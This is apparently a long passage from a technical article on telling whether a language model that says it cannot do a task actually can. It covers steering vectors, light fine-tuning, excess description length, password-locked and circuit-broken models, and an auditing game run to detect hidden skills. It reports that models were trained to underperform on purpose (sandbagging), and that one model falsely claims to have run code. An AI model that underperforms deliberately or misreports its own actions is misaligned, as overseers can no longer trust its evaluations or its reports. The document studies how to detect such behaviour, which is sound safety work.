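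A model's tendency to say no can carry information. Here it reflects the absence of any sign of an injection, and overriding it directly makes the model report injections without evidence. Deleting the refusal direction left the features behind this tendency working much as before, which may be why false alarms rose only to 7.3%. Without post-training, Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of trials that had none, and about as often in trials that had one. Post-training appears to have taught the model to recognize when no is the right answer, but also made it say no too often.

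Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues got both accurate and invented reports from Gemma 3 27B by adding a single vector to its activations, rather than ablating one. They computed the vector to separate states leading to "yes, I detect an injected thought" from states leading to "no". Each trial included an image. When the prompt asked about injected thoughts before asking about the image, the model normally reported no injections. With the vector added, it reported one in 80% of trials and named the right concept as a thought in 38.7%, with one false alarm in 12 trials without an injection.

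With the same questions in the opposite order, the vector mainly made the model invent thoughts. The model reported injected thoughts in 83% of the trials without an injection, naming things like "apple" and "happiness". With a third prompt, it said yes more often but still named the right thought in only 2.7% of trials. A vector that recovers a hidden skill under one wording may therefore cause fabrications under another, and an auditor can't assume that the false-alarm rate is the same for both.

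Changing the prompt alone can also make a model detect far more injections. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters a document explaining how a model might be able to detect an injection. The model then identified 39.9% of injections, with false positives in 0.8% of trials. According to Macar and colleagues, the detection rate without such accurate information was 0.3%. These results are not directly comparable with those for the ablated Gemma, because the experiment used a different model and only nine concepts, and the injection affected only an earlier part of the conversation. They still support changing the prompt before removing anything from the model's activations, since the informative prompt produced few false positives.

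## Light fine-tuning: releasing a skill or teaching it

If changing the prompt, the opening words and the activations all fail to make a model attempt a task it said it could not do, an auditor can train the model a little further. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answers to a set of requests more probable. Light fine-tuning uses very few examples or adjusts very few weights.

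Suppose a model always says that it cannot count the letters in French number names, so it scores 0%. An auditor trains it on 100 correct answers, and it then scores 90% on other numbers. Each training answer shows an assistant accepting the request and counting correctly. The same scores could therefore result whether the training stopped the model from denying a skill it already had or taught it the skill.

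Two models with the same measured ability can respond differently to the same training. *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) proves that a forecast based only on measured ability must then be wrong about at least one of them by at least half the difference. If two models both score 0%, and a brief training run raises one by 60 points and the other by 2, any such forecast will be off by at least 29 points for one of them. An auditor therefore needs to consider how the model learned as well as its score.

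### Counting the bits that training adds

One way to do this is to follow the model's loss, which measures how improbable the model found each correct answer. The unit is the bit, as it was for the cost of a prefill:

ℓ(θ; x, y) = −log₂ p(y | x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for the request and y for the correct answer. If the model gives an answer a probability of 25%, the loss is 2 bits, and at 87% it is about 0.2 bits.

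Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use these losses to estimate how much a model has learned from a dataset that will also help it with new questions. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is

EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)]

The sum runs over the n training examples. θᵢ₋₁ are the parameters after training on the first i − 1 examples, so the first term is the loss on example i before the model has trained on it. θ* are the parameters at the end of training, which may include several more passes through the same examples. L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. Each bracket therefore compares the model's loss on an example it had not yet seen with its typical loss on such an example after training.

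Donoway and colleagues explain the sum with a story about Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model. Alice has the requests and the correct answers, Bob has only the requests, and Alice wants Bob to end up with the same trained model as hers. Sending him the answers takes less data than sending the trained model's billions of parameters. She encodes each answer using the model's current predictions. The higher the probability the model gives an answer, the fewer bits it takes. Bob decodes the answer, and both train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies still match for the next example.

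In total, Alice sends as many bits as the sum of the losses. Encoding the same number of new answers with the finished model would still take n · L_test(θ*) bits, because the model can't predict them perfectly. EDL is the first number minus the second, and it represents what the model has learned from the answers and can use on new questions.

Two invented training runs show how the measure works. The auditor scores only the number in each answer, so a loss of 2 bits means the model gives the right count a 25% probability once it has started to answer. Both runs use 100 examples and end with a test loss of 0.2 bits. In the fast run, the losses on the first three examples are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and every later loss is 0.2. In the slow run, the loss falls in equal steps from 2.0 to 0.2.

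| | Fast run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| Bits Alice sends for 100 answers | 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 97 × 0.2 = 22.9 | 100 × 1.1 = 110 |
| Bits the finished model needs for 100 new answers | 20 | 20 |
| EDL | 2.9 | 90 |

The finished models predict new answers equally well. The fast run is consistent with a model that could already count and only had to learn which task the examples required. The slow run looks more like teaching, since the model still predicted the counts poorly after dozens of examples.

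A low EDL is informative only if the model has improved a lot. If the loss had stayed at 2.0 bits throughout the run and on the test, EDL would be zero because the model would have learned nothing.

### Random answers, single examples and answer formats

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to show what counts as learning under EDL. In one, the labels are random. With four equally likely labels, the model can't do better than 2 bits per example, so Alice sends 200 bits for 100 examples. The finished model also needs 200 bits for 100 new labels, so EDL is zero. The model may memorise every training label on later passes, but that doesn't lower its loss on new ones.

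An auditor can use this case as a check by repeating the training with shuffled French counts, as in the few-shot control. Any EDL that remains should come from the answer format or the usual range of counts.

In another case, one example is enough to identify the rule that applies. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and each predicts a different answer to the same question. The correct answer has a loss of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and training on it eliminates the other seven rules. The model incurs this loss only once, but its predictions improve on every later question. A very small EDL can therefore accompany a very large improvement.

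Donoway and colleagues also argue that a yes-or-no label can give a learner many bits about the rule, which is true when the label is surprising. If only one of the eight rules predicts "yes", a "yes" supplies 3 bits, but a "no" supplies only 0.19, and the expected amount is about 0.54 bits. A yes-or-no label can never supply more than one bit on average, which limits how much a learner can get from a small set of them.

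Some skills have many separate parts, and then learning can speed up before it slows down. Suppose a task depends on K unrelated facts, each example contains one of them at random, and seeing a fact once saves Δ bits whenever it comes up again. Donoway and colleagues derive the approximate EDL per example for n examples:

EDL/n ≈ (KΔ/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

With 20 facts worth 3 bits each, EDL per example rises from 0.54 bits for a training set of 10 examples to 0.90 for 36, then falls to 0.58 for 100. With few examples, many facts on the test are still new to the model, so it can't use much of what it has learned. In larger sets, the later examples mostly repeat facts it has already seen, which lowers the average. To draw this curve, an auditor has to train a fresh copy of the model for each dataset size.

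The early part of training can also mislead an auditor because models learn answer formats quickly. A model might learn within a few examples to write "The answer is 17" and take much longer to learn which number belongs there. In an audit of a false denial, the model learns to accept the task as it would learn part of the format. If it begins with an acceptance 1% of the time, the opening of the first training answer adds 6.6 bits to the loss, and later openings soon add almost nothing. This drop in loss would make the model seem to have learned something about French, even if it had only learned to accept the task.

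Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. The model computes the probability of those tokens with the correct opening already in place, much as it would with a prefill. A model that always says it can't count can therefore have a low loss on the counts before any training, which is some evidence that it can count.

The mixture of tasks in the test affects EDL too. If bomb drawings make up 1% of the test and learning to draw them saves 10 bits per drawing, the average test loss falls by only 0.1 bits. An auditor interested in one task the model said it could not do should train and test on that task alone.

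### Training a handful of parameters

Besides limiting the number of examples, an auditor can limit how many parameters the training may change. The researchers behind *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, chose parameters at random and trained only those. They measured how much of the gain from full fine-tuning remained:

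share recovered = (score with few parameters − original score) / (score after full fine-tuning − original score)

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap between a model's original score and its score after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands, still a small fraction of the total, recovered 95%. For a model that scores 20% originally and 80% after full fine-tuning, recovering half the gap would bring it to 50%, and recovering 95% would bring it to 77%. The share recovered followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters rose. This pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. The paper describes this only as a "potential route" to telling elicitation from teaching.

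The argument for elicitation is that a few parameters can't store much. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimate in *Physics of Language Models* that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If that also applies to a few parameters trained separately, which nobody has shown, 100 of them could hold about 200 bits. That is too few for a table of letter counts for the French numbers from 0 to 1,000, which would need about 4,000 bits at four bits per count. But 10,000 parameters could hold the whole table five times over. The estimate would rule out memorised answers for the smallest updates, but it is much weaker evidence against memorisation for the updates that recovered 95% of the gap.

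*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used an even smaller update. Adjusting only 13 parameters brought a version of Qwen2.5 with 8 billion parameters to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Those 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, the same as the sentence "Think it through in steps." in plain text. That is too little space to explain school mathematics, so most of the skill must have come from the model. But a sentence that short could still describe how to approach a problem, so the update might have made a real contribution.

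Morris and colleagues got this result with reinforcement learning. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, the models needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well, possibly because they had to learn the wording of the answers as well as how to get them right. An auditor who trains on written solutions may therefore need far more parameters than the skill requires. EDL can't yet measure the difference between the two methods, because Donoway and colleagues define it only for supervised training.

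### How elicitation and teaching differed in experiments

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) used EDL to compare the two kinds of learning on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When models already had a skill, a few bits were often enough to unlock a large part of their best performance, in many cases from a single example. Teaching a skill to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

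In the experiments that Donoway and colleagues summarise, EDL per token also fell steadily as the dataset grew when training elicited a skill, but rose at first when training taught one, as it does in the case of the 20 facts. They found this in models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and in TinyStories-1B.

These curves are hard to interpret when researchers can only guess which skills a model already had, so the strongest evidence comes from an experiment that changed the model's prior knowledge. The researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator. A task that had shown the teaching pattern then showed the elicitation pattern, and the information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Since the task stayed the same, the earlier training must have caused the change.

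The experiments also compared EDL with the number of trained parameters. Training a small set of parameters began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicited skills, and at 1 bit or more for taught ones. These thresholds mark where a small update reaches its capacity, so a value below 0.1 bits per parameter does not show that a skill was elicited. The slow run's 90 bits, spread over a million trained parameters, come to 0.00009 bits per parameter, which is far below both thresholds and shows only that the auditor trained many more parameters than necessary. Donoway and colleagues regard the exact values, and the reason for them, as open questions.

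### Why a few bits may not be enough

A small EDL shows that training added little information, but the model may have needed that information to do the task. Suppose an auditor invents the word "blorp" to mean twice a number plus one, and a model says that it cannot work out the blorp of 30. The denial is true, because the model cannot know what the word means. The auditor then trains it on one example, "the blorp of 30 is 61". If the model had been choosing among eight likely rules, the example supplies about 3 bits of information, and the model may get every later blorp right. EDL is as low as in the fast run, even though the model could not have done the task before training.

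The model could already double and add, and the example supplied the definition. *Think Big, Teach Small* studies this kind of learning in prompts. It treats few-shot prompting as teaching a learner with strong prior expectations, and tests whether GPT models can identify simple algorithmic concepts from a few examples. A model with good prior expectations needs few examples to pick up a simple rule, whether or not it has seen that rule before.

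An auditor can deal with this by asking what the few bits might have specified. For the French numbers, 3 bits could specify whether hyphens count as letters, but not how to spell "quatre-vingt-dix-sept". If the original request had already explained the hyphen rule, the training would have had little to supply except the willingness to answer.

EDL also depends on the training settings. Models usually train on several examples at once, and EDL counts the loss on each one before the update. If the fast run used batches of ten, and each batch improved the model as much as one example did before, the first ten examples would each have a loss of 2.0 bits, the next ten 1.0 and the next ten 0.5. EDL would be 29 bits instead of 2.9 for the same model and skill. A low learning rate makes each update smaller, which can also make the loss fall more slowly. A single run gives only an estimate, since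 another sample of examples would give a somewhat different figure.

No agreed number of bits therefore separates elicitation from teaching. Comparing tasks trained with the same settings is more informative. The auditor could train separate copies of the model to give letter counts for number names in French, in English, where it already answers correctly, and in an invented language. If the French learning curve is much closer to the English curve than to the invented-language curve, the model probably knew how to do the French task before training.

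*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons like these to look for tendencies rather than skills. One model tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code that it has no way to run. For the larger models, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters called an adapter. They trained a random share of the adapter on blatant examples of a behaviour and compared the result with that of training the whole adapter.

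With 5% of the adapter, Qwen reached 64% of the full score for claiming to have run code. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in it. The comparison worked only when Kane and colleagues trained the right number of parameters. When they trained too few, the models learned nothing, and when they trained all of them, the models learned the new behaviours as well as the old ones.

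Another of their results shows that slow learning doesn't prove a skill was absent. Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, learned to do so readily with 5% of the adapter, but it needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in modern Greek. Gemma can presumably write Greek when asked, so the extra training probably went into changing its habits. A strong habit of denying a task could delay learning in the same way.

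The method also missed a tendency to leave long tasks unfinished in certain contexts, which Kane and colleagues had trained into a Qwen3-8B model. Training 5% of the model's parameters on unfinished answers did not bring out the tendency, perhaps because the task involved lists instead of prose. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false positives or false negatives.

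The Qwen result also shows that light fine-tuning, like prefilling and ablation, can produce made-up successes. After a small amount of training, the model claimed much more often to have run code, which it can't do.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

For factual knowledge, an auditor can avoid most of the argument about bits by keeping the test answers out of the training examples. Suppose a model says it has no information about the birth years of nineteenth-century botanists. The auditor trains it on the birth years of 50 botanists and then asks about 50 others. One botanist's birth year doesn't reveal an unrelated botanist's, so correct answers about the second group must come from the original weights or from luck.

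Information theory gives the same result. Let F₁ be the facts used for training, F₂ the facts in the test, θ the original parameters and θ′ the parameters after training. If F₁ reveals nothing about F₂ beyond what θ already contains, then

I(θ′; F₂) ≤ I(θ; F₂)

where I measures how many bits one thing carries about another. Training can make knowledge of F₂ easier to reach, but it can't create any. This holds however many parameters the auditor trains and whatever the EDL turns out to be.

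If the training shows the model that the birth years fall within a span of 80 years, a guess has about a 1 in 80 chance of being right. Guessing would produce five or more correct years out of 50 in fewer than 1 in 2,000 tests. Forty correct years would leave no reasonable doubt that the model knew many of them when it said it had no information.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) applies this design to unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. If a model fails every question on a subject after unlearning, it may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped showing it. A denial leaves the same uncertainty. The researchers used several common unlearning methods, including training on incorrect facts, then trained the resulting models on some of the missing facts and tested them on others.

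For every method, the researchers recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning, so a model that once scored 75% would return to at least 66%. The figure applies to facts learned in pre-training, and to cases where unlearning had left the model's performance on other tasks largely intact. The researchers also compared these facts with facts they had added by fine-tuning, which some tests of unlearning use instead. Facts from pre-training are more relevant to false denials, since models learn most of what they know at that stage.

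The design depends on the test facts being independent of the training facts. If the training set includes a botanist's birth year, the model could use it to answer a test question about the birth year of the botanist's twin or the year the botanist turned 40. An auditor should remove such pairs before training and make sure that no fact appears in both sets under different wording.

Skills that rest on a general rule suit the design less well, because the rule carries over from the training examples to the test:

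| Denied task | Training examples | Test | What the training could still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving botanists' birth years | 50 botanists | 50 others | The answer format and the usual range of years |
| Translating single words into Korean | Kitchen tools | Animals | Parts that compound words share |
| Counting letters in French number names | English animal names | French numbers | A method of counting |
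| Drawing a bomb in ASCII art | Kites and teapots | A bomb | Much of the skill of drawing |

Vocabulary works nearly as well as birth years, because learning the Korean word for "spoon" doesn't help a model work out the word for "hedgehog". The French counting task is partly suitable. Training on English animal names can't teach French spelling, so a correct letter count for "quatre-vingt-dix-sept" shows that the model already knew how to spell it, but the model may have learned to count letters from the examples. Drawing suits the design worst, because a model trained to draw kites and teapots may have learned how to build shapes from slashes and brackets. If so, its ability to draw a good bomb would come from the training.

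Failure on the test facts is weaker evidence than success. The model may lack the knowledge, or the training may have damaged it, as when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on labels alone and it got worse at mathematics. Testing the trained model on facts it gave freely before training would show whether the training had damaged it.

For skills that rest on a rule, an auditor can instead train the model on its own answers, so that no solutions come from outside. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such a method for base models. The model's predictions in one round of few-shot prompting become the examples for the next, and the predictions must also be logically consistent. With about 2,000 data points, repeated fine-tuning in this way recovered 91% to 99% of the gain from training on correct answers. The model therefore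 didn't need to be given the correct answers to achieve nearly all of that gain, although the consistency requirement may have helped it choose among its predictions.

With about 30,000 data points, training on correct answers gave better results. The post's explanation is that larger training runs probably teach a model something new as well as eliciting what it can already do. An auditor could run the same comparison at several dataset sizes and rely only on the sizes where correct answers add little. If the model always says it can't do the task, it produces no answers to train on, so the auditor would first have to get some with a prefill or unrelated few-shot examples.

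## How the methods do on models whose hidden skill is known

A model that draws a bomb after fine-tuning may have learned to draw from the training, and one that still draws nothing may be able to draw anyway. To measure how often a method misleads them in each direction, researchers need models whose real skill they already know. Such models rarely occur naturally, so researchers make them by training a capable model to do badly unless its prompt contains a password.

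*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced these password-locked models. The paper was about sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, but password-locked models can also show how well the methods in a feasibility test work.

### How a password hides a skill

To lock a model, the researchers train it on two sets of answers to the same kind of request. Let x be a request, weak(x) a poor answer and strong(x) a good one. The training set is

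D = {(x, weak(x))} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong(x))}

For programming, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate the poorer answers of a model with 1 billion whenever the password was missing. The locked model's score with the password shows what its weights can do, and its score without the password is what an auditor would see. Researchers can try an elicitation method without the password and check how much of the gap between the two scores it closes.

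The password must not help with the task itself. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if a reasonable prompt, one that does not effectively provide the capability, brings it out. For translating single French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator would be reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary would not. A meaningless password gives the model no information about how to do the task, so a higher score with it is good evidence that the skill was already in the weights.

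### What training brought back

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on programming, competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and the multiple-choice test MMLU. They fine-tuned the models on correct answers without using the password. On the three tasks that need long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. A multiple-choice answer is one letter, which gives about 2 bits of information to a model guessing among four options, whereas a worked program shows the model how to construct a whole answer.

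The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often scored far below what they scored with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they received. An auditor who trains a model on mediocre drawings may therefore underestimate how well it can draw.

As a check, the researchers also fine-tuned the locked model on answers from the weak model it had learned to imitate. It should have learned nothing new from these answers, but its correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Some of the gain from fine-tuning can therefore come from training itself, perhaps because training disturbs the lock.

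Training on demonstrations from one area often restored performance in others. Training on one branch of mathematics worked as well as training on all of them, while the results on MMLU varied by subject. But training on an area that the researchers had never locked did little to restore performance in the locked areas.

Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and bug explanations when the weak answers were good enough to start from. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model imitated the 1-billion-parameter model, which was so bad at mathematics that there was seldom a right answer to reward. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens from a fixed distribution, reinforcement learning had no good answers to reward.

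A lock added at the end of training might come off too easily to represent a natural failure. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models that applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models locked from the start of their training could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards.

These experiments provide little evidence about how well prompting works. Greenblatt and colleagues did not specifically train their models to resist clever prompts, and they consider the models a poor fit for testing prompting methods.

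### Harder locks

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) used a technique called circuit breaking to make the hidden skills of some password-locked models harder to bring out. Circuit breaking trains a model's internal activations, as well as its output, to differ when the password is missing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning still brought out hidden skills in *The Elicitation Game*, but steering, which adds a vector to the activations, failed on the circuit-broken models.

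*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several methods on Mistral-based models of both kinds. The "instruct" models are the ones with assistant training. Scores are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, averaged over five runs for the last four methods.

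| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five few-shot examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training a few chosen attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

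Full fine-tuning left the password-locked instruct model no better than chance, which is 25% with four options, so an auditor who used only that method would have found no sign of a skill. Prefilling a few words brought the same model to 50%. On the circuit-broken base model, prefilling reached 61%, while five examples left the score near chance. No method worked well on all four models, so a failure with any one method is weak evidence that a skill is missing.

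Fine-tuning may have done badly on the password-locked pair because it had too little data. Niyigaba and colleagues trained on four demonstrations in their experiments on prompted sandbagging, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred on MMLU. The results also varied a lot between runs. Full fine-tuning of the password-locked base model averaged 28%, with a standard deviation of 17 points over five trials.

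The last row of the table comes from the method Niyigaba and colleagues propose. They compare the model's attention heads with and without a prefill, and look for heads whose activity becomes less coordinated with that of related heads when the model does badly. They then train only those heads.

They also tested whether switching such heads off would be enough to reveal the hidden skill, using ordinary models instructed to answer badly. Switching off the chosen heads raised Mistral-24B's MMLU score from 24% to 53%, while switching off the same number of random heads gave 22%. When the models were instructed to answer correctly, switching off the chosen heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points in any of the 16 comparisons, so it did little damage to the skill itself.

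In the same experiments, a method's success depended heavily on the model. When the models were instructed to answer badly, five few-shot examples raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%.

### An audit without the answers

In these studies, the researchers knew which models hid a skill. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a game in which the auditors did not know. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which hid a skill, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which models these were and on which tasks they hid it. A referee enforced the rules.

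The tasks were reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), programming (BigCodeBench), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), tic-tac-toe, and capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model searches an isolated computer for a hidden string. A model counted as hiding a skill if it scored at least 10 points higher with its password than without it on at least one task, and the difference was statistically significant on 100 questions. Benign models, which hid nothing, could score no more than 5 points below the models they came from on any task in the game.

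McNemar's significance test uses only the questions whose result changes. If the password turns 15 wrong answers right and 5 right answers wrong, the gain is 10 points. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the result passes the usual 5% threshold. If the password instead turns 20 wrong answers right and 10 right answers wrong, the gain is still 10 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so the result does not pass.

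The red team gave three of its models odd habits to confuse the blue team. The last two columns show how strongly the blue team believed that each model was hiding a skill, before and after the team was allowed to train the models.

| Model | How the red team made it | Hidden skill | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Devstral-Small, trained to overuse double negatives and repeat answer options | None | 92% | 92% |
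| Cedar | Llama 3.3 70B, trained to imitate a Llama model with 8 billion parameters | Several tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Mistral-Large, trained to switch languages now and then | None | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Llama 3.3 70B, trained to fail at tool use and given Baobab's habits | Capture-the-flag | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Llama 3.1 8B, padded with 300 layers that do nothing | None | 95% | 95% |

The blue team spent its first 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models, and classified only Oak correctly. It reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". With another 80 person-hours and permission to train, it got Cedar and Maple right but Oak wrong, so two of its five classifications were correct. Tossing a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its beliefs, because the rules required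 at least 90% for a model that hid a skill and at most 50% for a benign one.

Cedar was hard to catch because its mistakes looked genuine. With the password, it correctly counted 11 musical instruments in a list that included five trombones. Without the password, it worked through the list in much the same way but answered 8. The password was three tokens that Llama's training had never used, placed before the developer's instructions. It raised Cedar's score on the reasoning puzzles from 75% to 90%, on capture-the-flag from 31% to 58% and on tic-tac-toe from 59% to 96%.

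The blue team made the opposite mistake with Yew, which nominally has 73 billion parameters but does the same computation as an 8-billion-parameter model and performed like one. The team expected more from a model of that size, so it read ordinary failures, such as repeating commands that had already failed, as signs that Yew was hiding its ability. An auditor who expects a model to be able to draw could misread a true "I cannot" in the same way.

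The blue team also used probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise deception from a model's activations. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores, but Baobab's double negatives also triggered high scores. The team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

### Prompts that raised every kind of model

Most of the blue team's early mistakes came from prompting. The team tried few-shot examples and 16 system prompts, expecting them to improve a model with a hidden skill more than a benign one. There was no obvious reason for some prompts, such as Bible verses, to help any model, so the team treated an improvement after one of them as especially suspicious.

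Benign models also improved after these prompts. Across prompts and tasks, Cedar gained less than Yew and less than the unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama that the team had for comparison. Different models also responded to different prompts, so a prompt's effect on the comparison model did not show its effect on another benign model. The team correctly suspected Oak after an 8-point gain on capture-the-flag, but the prompts also led to several false alarms.

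Sampling error made the work harder. In a practice game, an instruction to be "helpful, harmless and honest" seemed to raise one locked model's science score by 10 points, but the gain did not appear consistently when the team repeated the test. Afterwards, the researchers found that the same instruction left that model's score unchanged but reliably brought out a different model's hidden programming skill. The team had not discovered this in the time available.

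### One demonstration

Once it could train the models, the blue team relied mainly on fine-tuning with a single example. For each task, it took one transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a problem that was hard for the model under test, and trained the tested model on it for many epochs (passes through the same text). It expected one example to bring out a hidden skill while teaching a benign model very little.

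This worked on both models with hidden skills. Cedar improved on every task by roughly as much as it had been holding back, and it ended above the score it got with the password. The team ran out of time to train on capture-the-flag, but the researchers did so after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

Training on a different task was less dependable. One science transcript raised Cedar's capture-the-flag score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. Oak, which hid only one skill, gained nothing on capture-the-flag from examples of reasoning puzzles or programming. Similarly, a model that denies only that it can draw bombs might keep denying it after training on drawings of kites.

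### Gains the password does not explain

Researchers can use the password to judge how much of a gain came from skill the model already had. They divide the gain from an elicitation method by the gain from the password, so 100% means the method did as well as the password. For Oak, the password raised the capture-the-flag score from 28% to 41%, a gain of 13 points. Training raised it by about 35 points, roughly 270% of the password's gain. Either the training added skill or the password did not bring out everything Oak could do.

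Both are probably true. The unmodified Llama model scored 56% on capture-the-flag, so the training that created Oak seems to have lowered its score by 15 points even with the password. One demonstration may have restored those points, but Oak would still be at about 63%, some 7 points above the original model. A formatting mistake can look like a missing skill. One of Oak's common failures was a wrong label in its tool commands, which kept the software from running them, and a correct transcript shows the right label. According to Taylor and colleagues, the red team noted that a program accepting the wrong label might have removed the gap altogether.

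Benign models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond after one demonstration. The unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 10 points on part of BIG-Bench Hard, and gained the same amount when the demonstration came from a programming task instead. A programming transcript is very unlikely to teach a model to solve word puzzles, so that gain probably reflects ability the model wasn't using, or better formatting of its answers.

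Such gains were false alarms for the blue team, because it was looking for models that the red team had trained to hold back. An auditor of false denials asks only whether the model could have done the task. The feasibility test is therefore right when a demonstration brings out an ability that a benign model already had, and gives a false positive when the demonstration teaches it the ability.

Tic-tac-toe shows how that can happen. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win or draw by repeating the moves in the transcript, and most models reached nearly 100% after training on a single game. An auditor would make the same mistake by training a model on a drawing of a bomb and then asking it for one, because the model could copy the drawing. Cedar's 41-point gain is better evidence, since the science transcript contained no tic-tac-toe moves to copy. It is also close to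 the 37-point gain from using the password.

The blue team's way of choosing results inflated all of these gains. It trained for many epochs and kept the epoch with the largest gain on the test itself. Suppose training changes nothing and a model's true score is 50%. On 100 questions, chance typically moves a measured score by about 5 points. The best of ten independent measurements would average nearly 58%, which looks like an 8-point gain. Neighbouring epochs give similar answers, so the real bias is smaller, but it could account for part of a 10-point gain in a benign model. Niyigaba and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their settings on 400 separate questions.

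After the game, the researchers also tried adding random noise to the weights, hoping it would damage the lock sooner than the skill. They divided the best score at any noise level by the score without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the model was holding back and 1.04 on tasks where it wasn't. Picking the best noise level biases the ratio upwards in the same way, so a ratio slightly above one doesn't show that the noise released any hidden skill.

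### When removing refusals releases nothing

The blue team also tried anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Refusals dropped to nearly zero, but no model got better at any of the tasks, and most scores fell considerably. Trying other training settings after the game did not help.

Earlier studies, including the Elicitation Game, recovered hidden performance with this kind of training. Taylor and colleagues point out that those studies often used training data much closer to the tests. Such data makes success more likely but also risks teaching the tested skill to a benign model, so some of the earlier gains may have come from practice on similar material.

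Anti-refusal training unsurprisingly failed on Cedar, which had never refused the questions but answered them as a weaker model would. An auditor who had tried only this method would have concluded that Cedar could do no better than 75% on the reasoning puzzles, when a meaningless password raised its score to 90%. Failing to draw out a skill does not prove that the model lacks it, even when the training method used has worked before.

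### From locked models to false denials

Locked models hold back in a different way from models that say they cannot do a task. Cedar attempts nearly everything, but its lock makes the attempts worse. A model that says it cannot draw a bomb makes no attempt, so how well it would draw one is unknown.

This changes which results are likely to carry over. The blue team struggled because Cedar's failures looked like honest ones, whereas an auditor can easily find a denial in the transcript. Methods that mainly get a model to attempt a task, such as acceptance examples and prefilling, had little to change in Cedar and may do better on a model that openly declines. Anti-refusal training may also do better for the same reason, but it would weaken the model's safeguards, and an audit of permitted tasks doesn't need it.

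Reinforcement learning may do worse on a model that always says it can't do the task, because it needs some right answers to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models produced some, but such a model would produce none. Fine-tuning on demonstrations avoids this problem because someone else supplies the answers, so it is the method most likely to work on such a model too, but also the most likely to teach it the skill.

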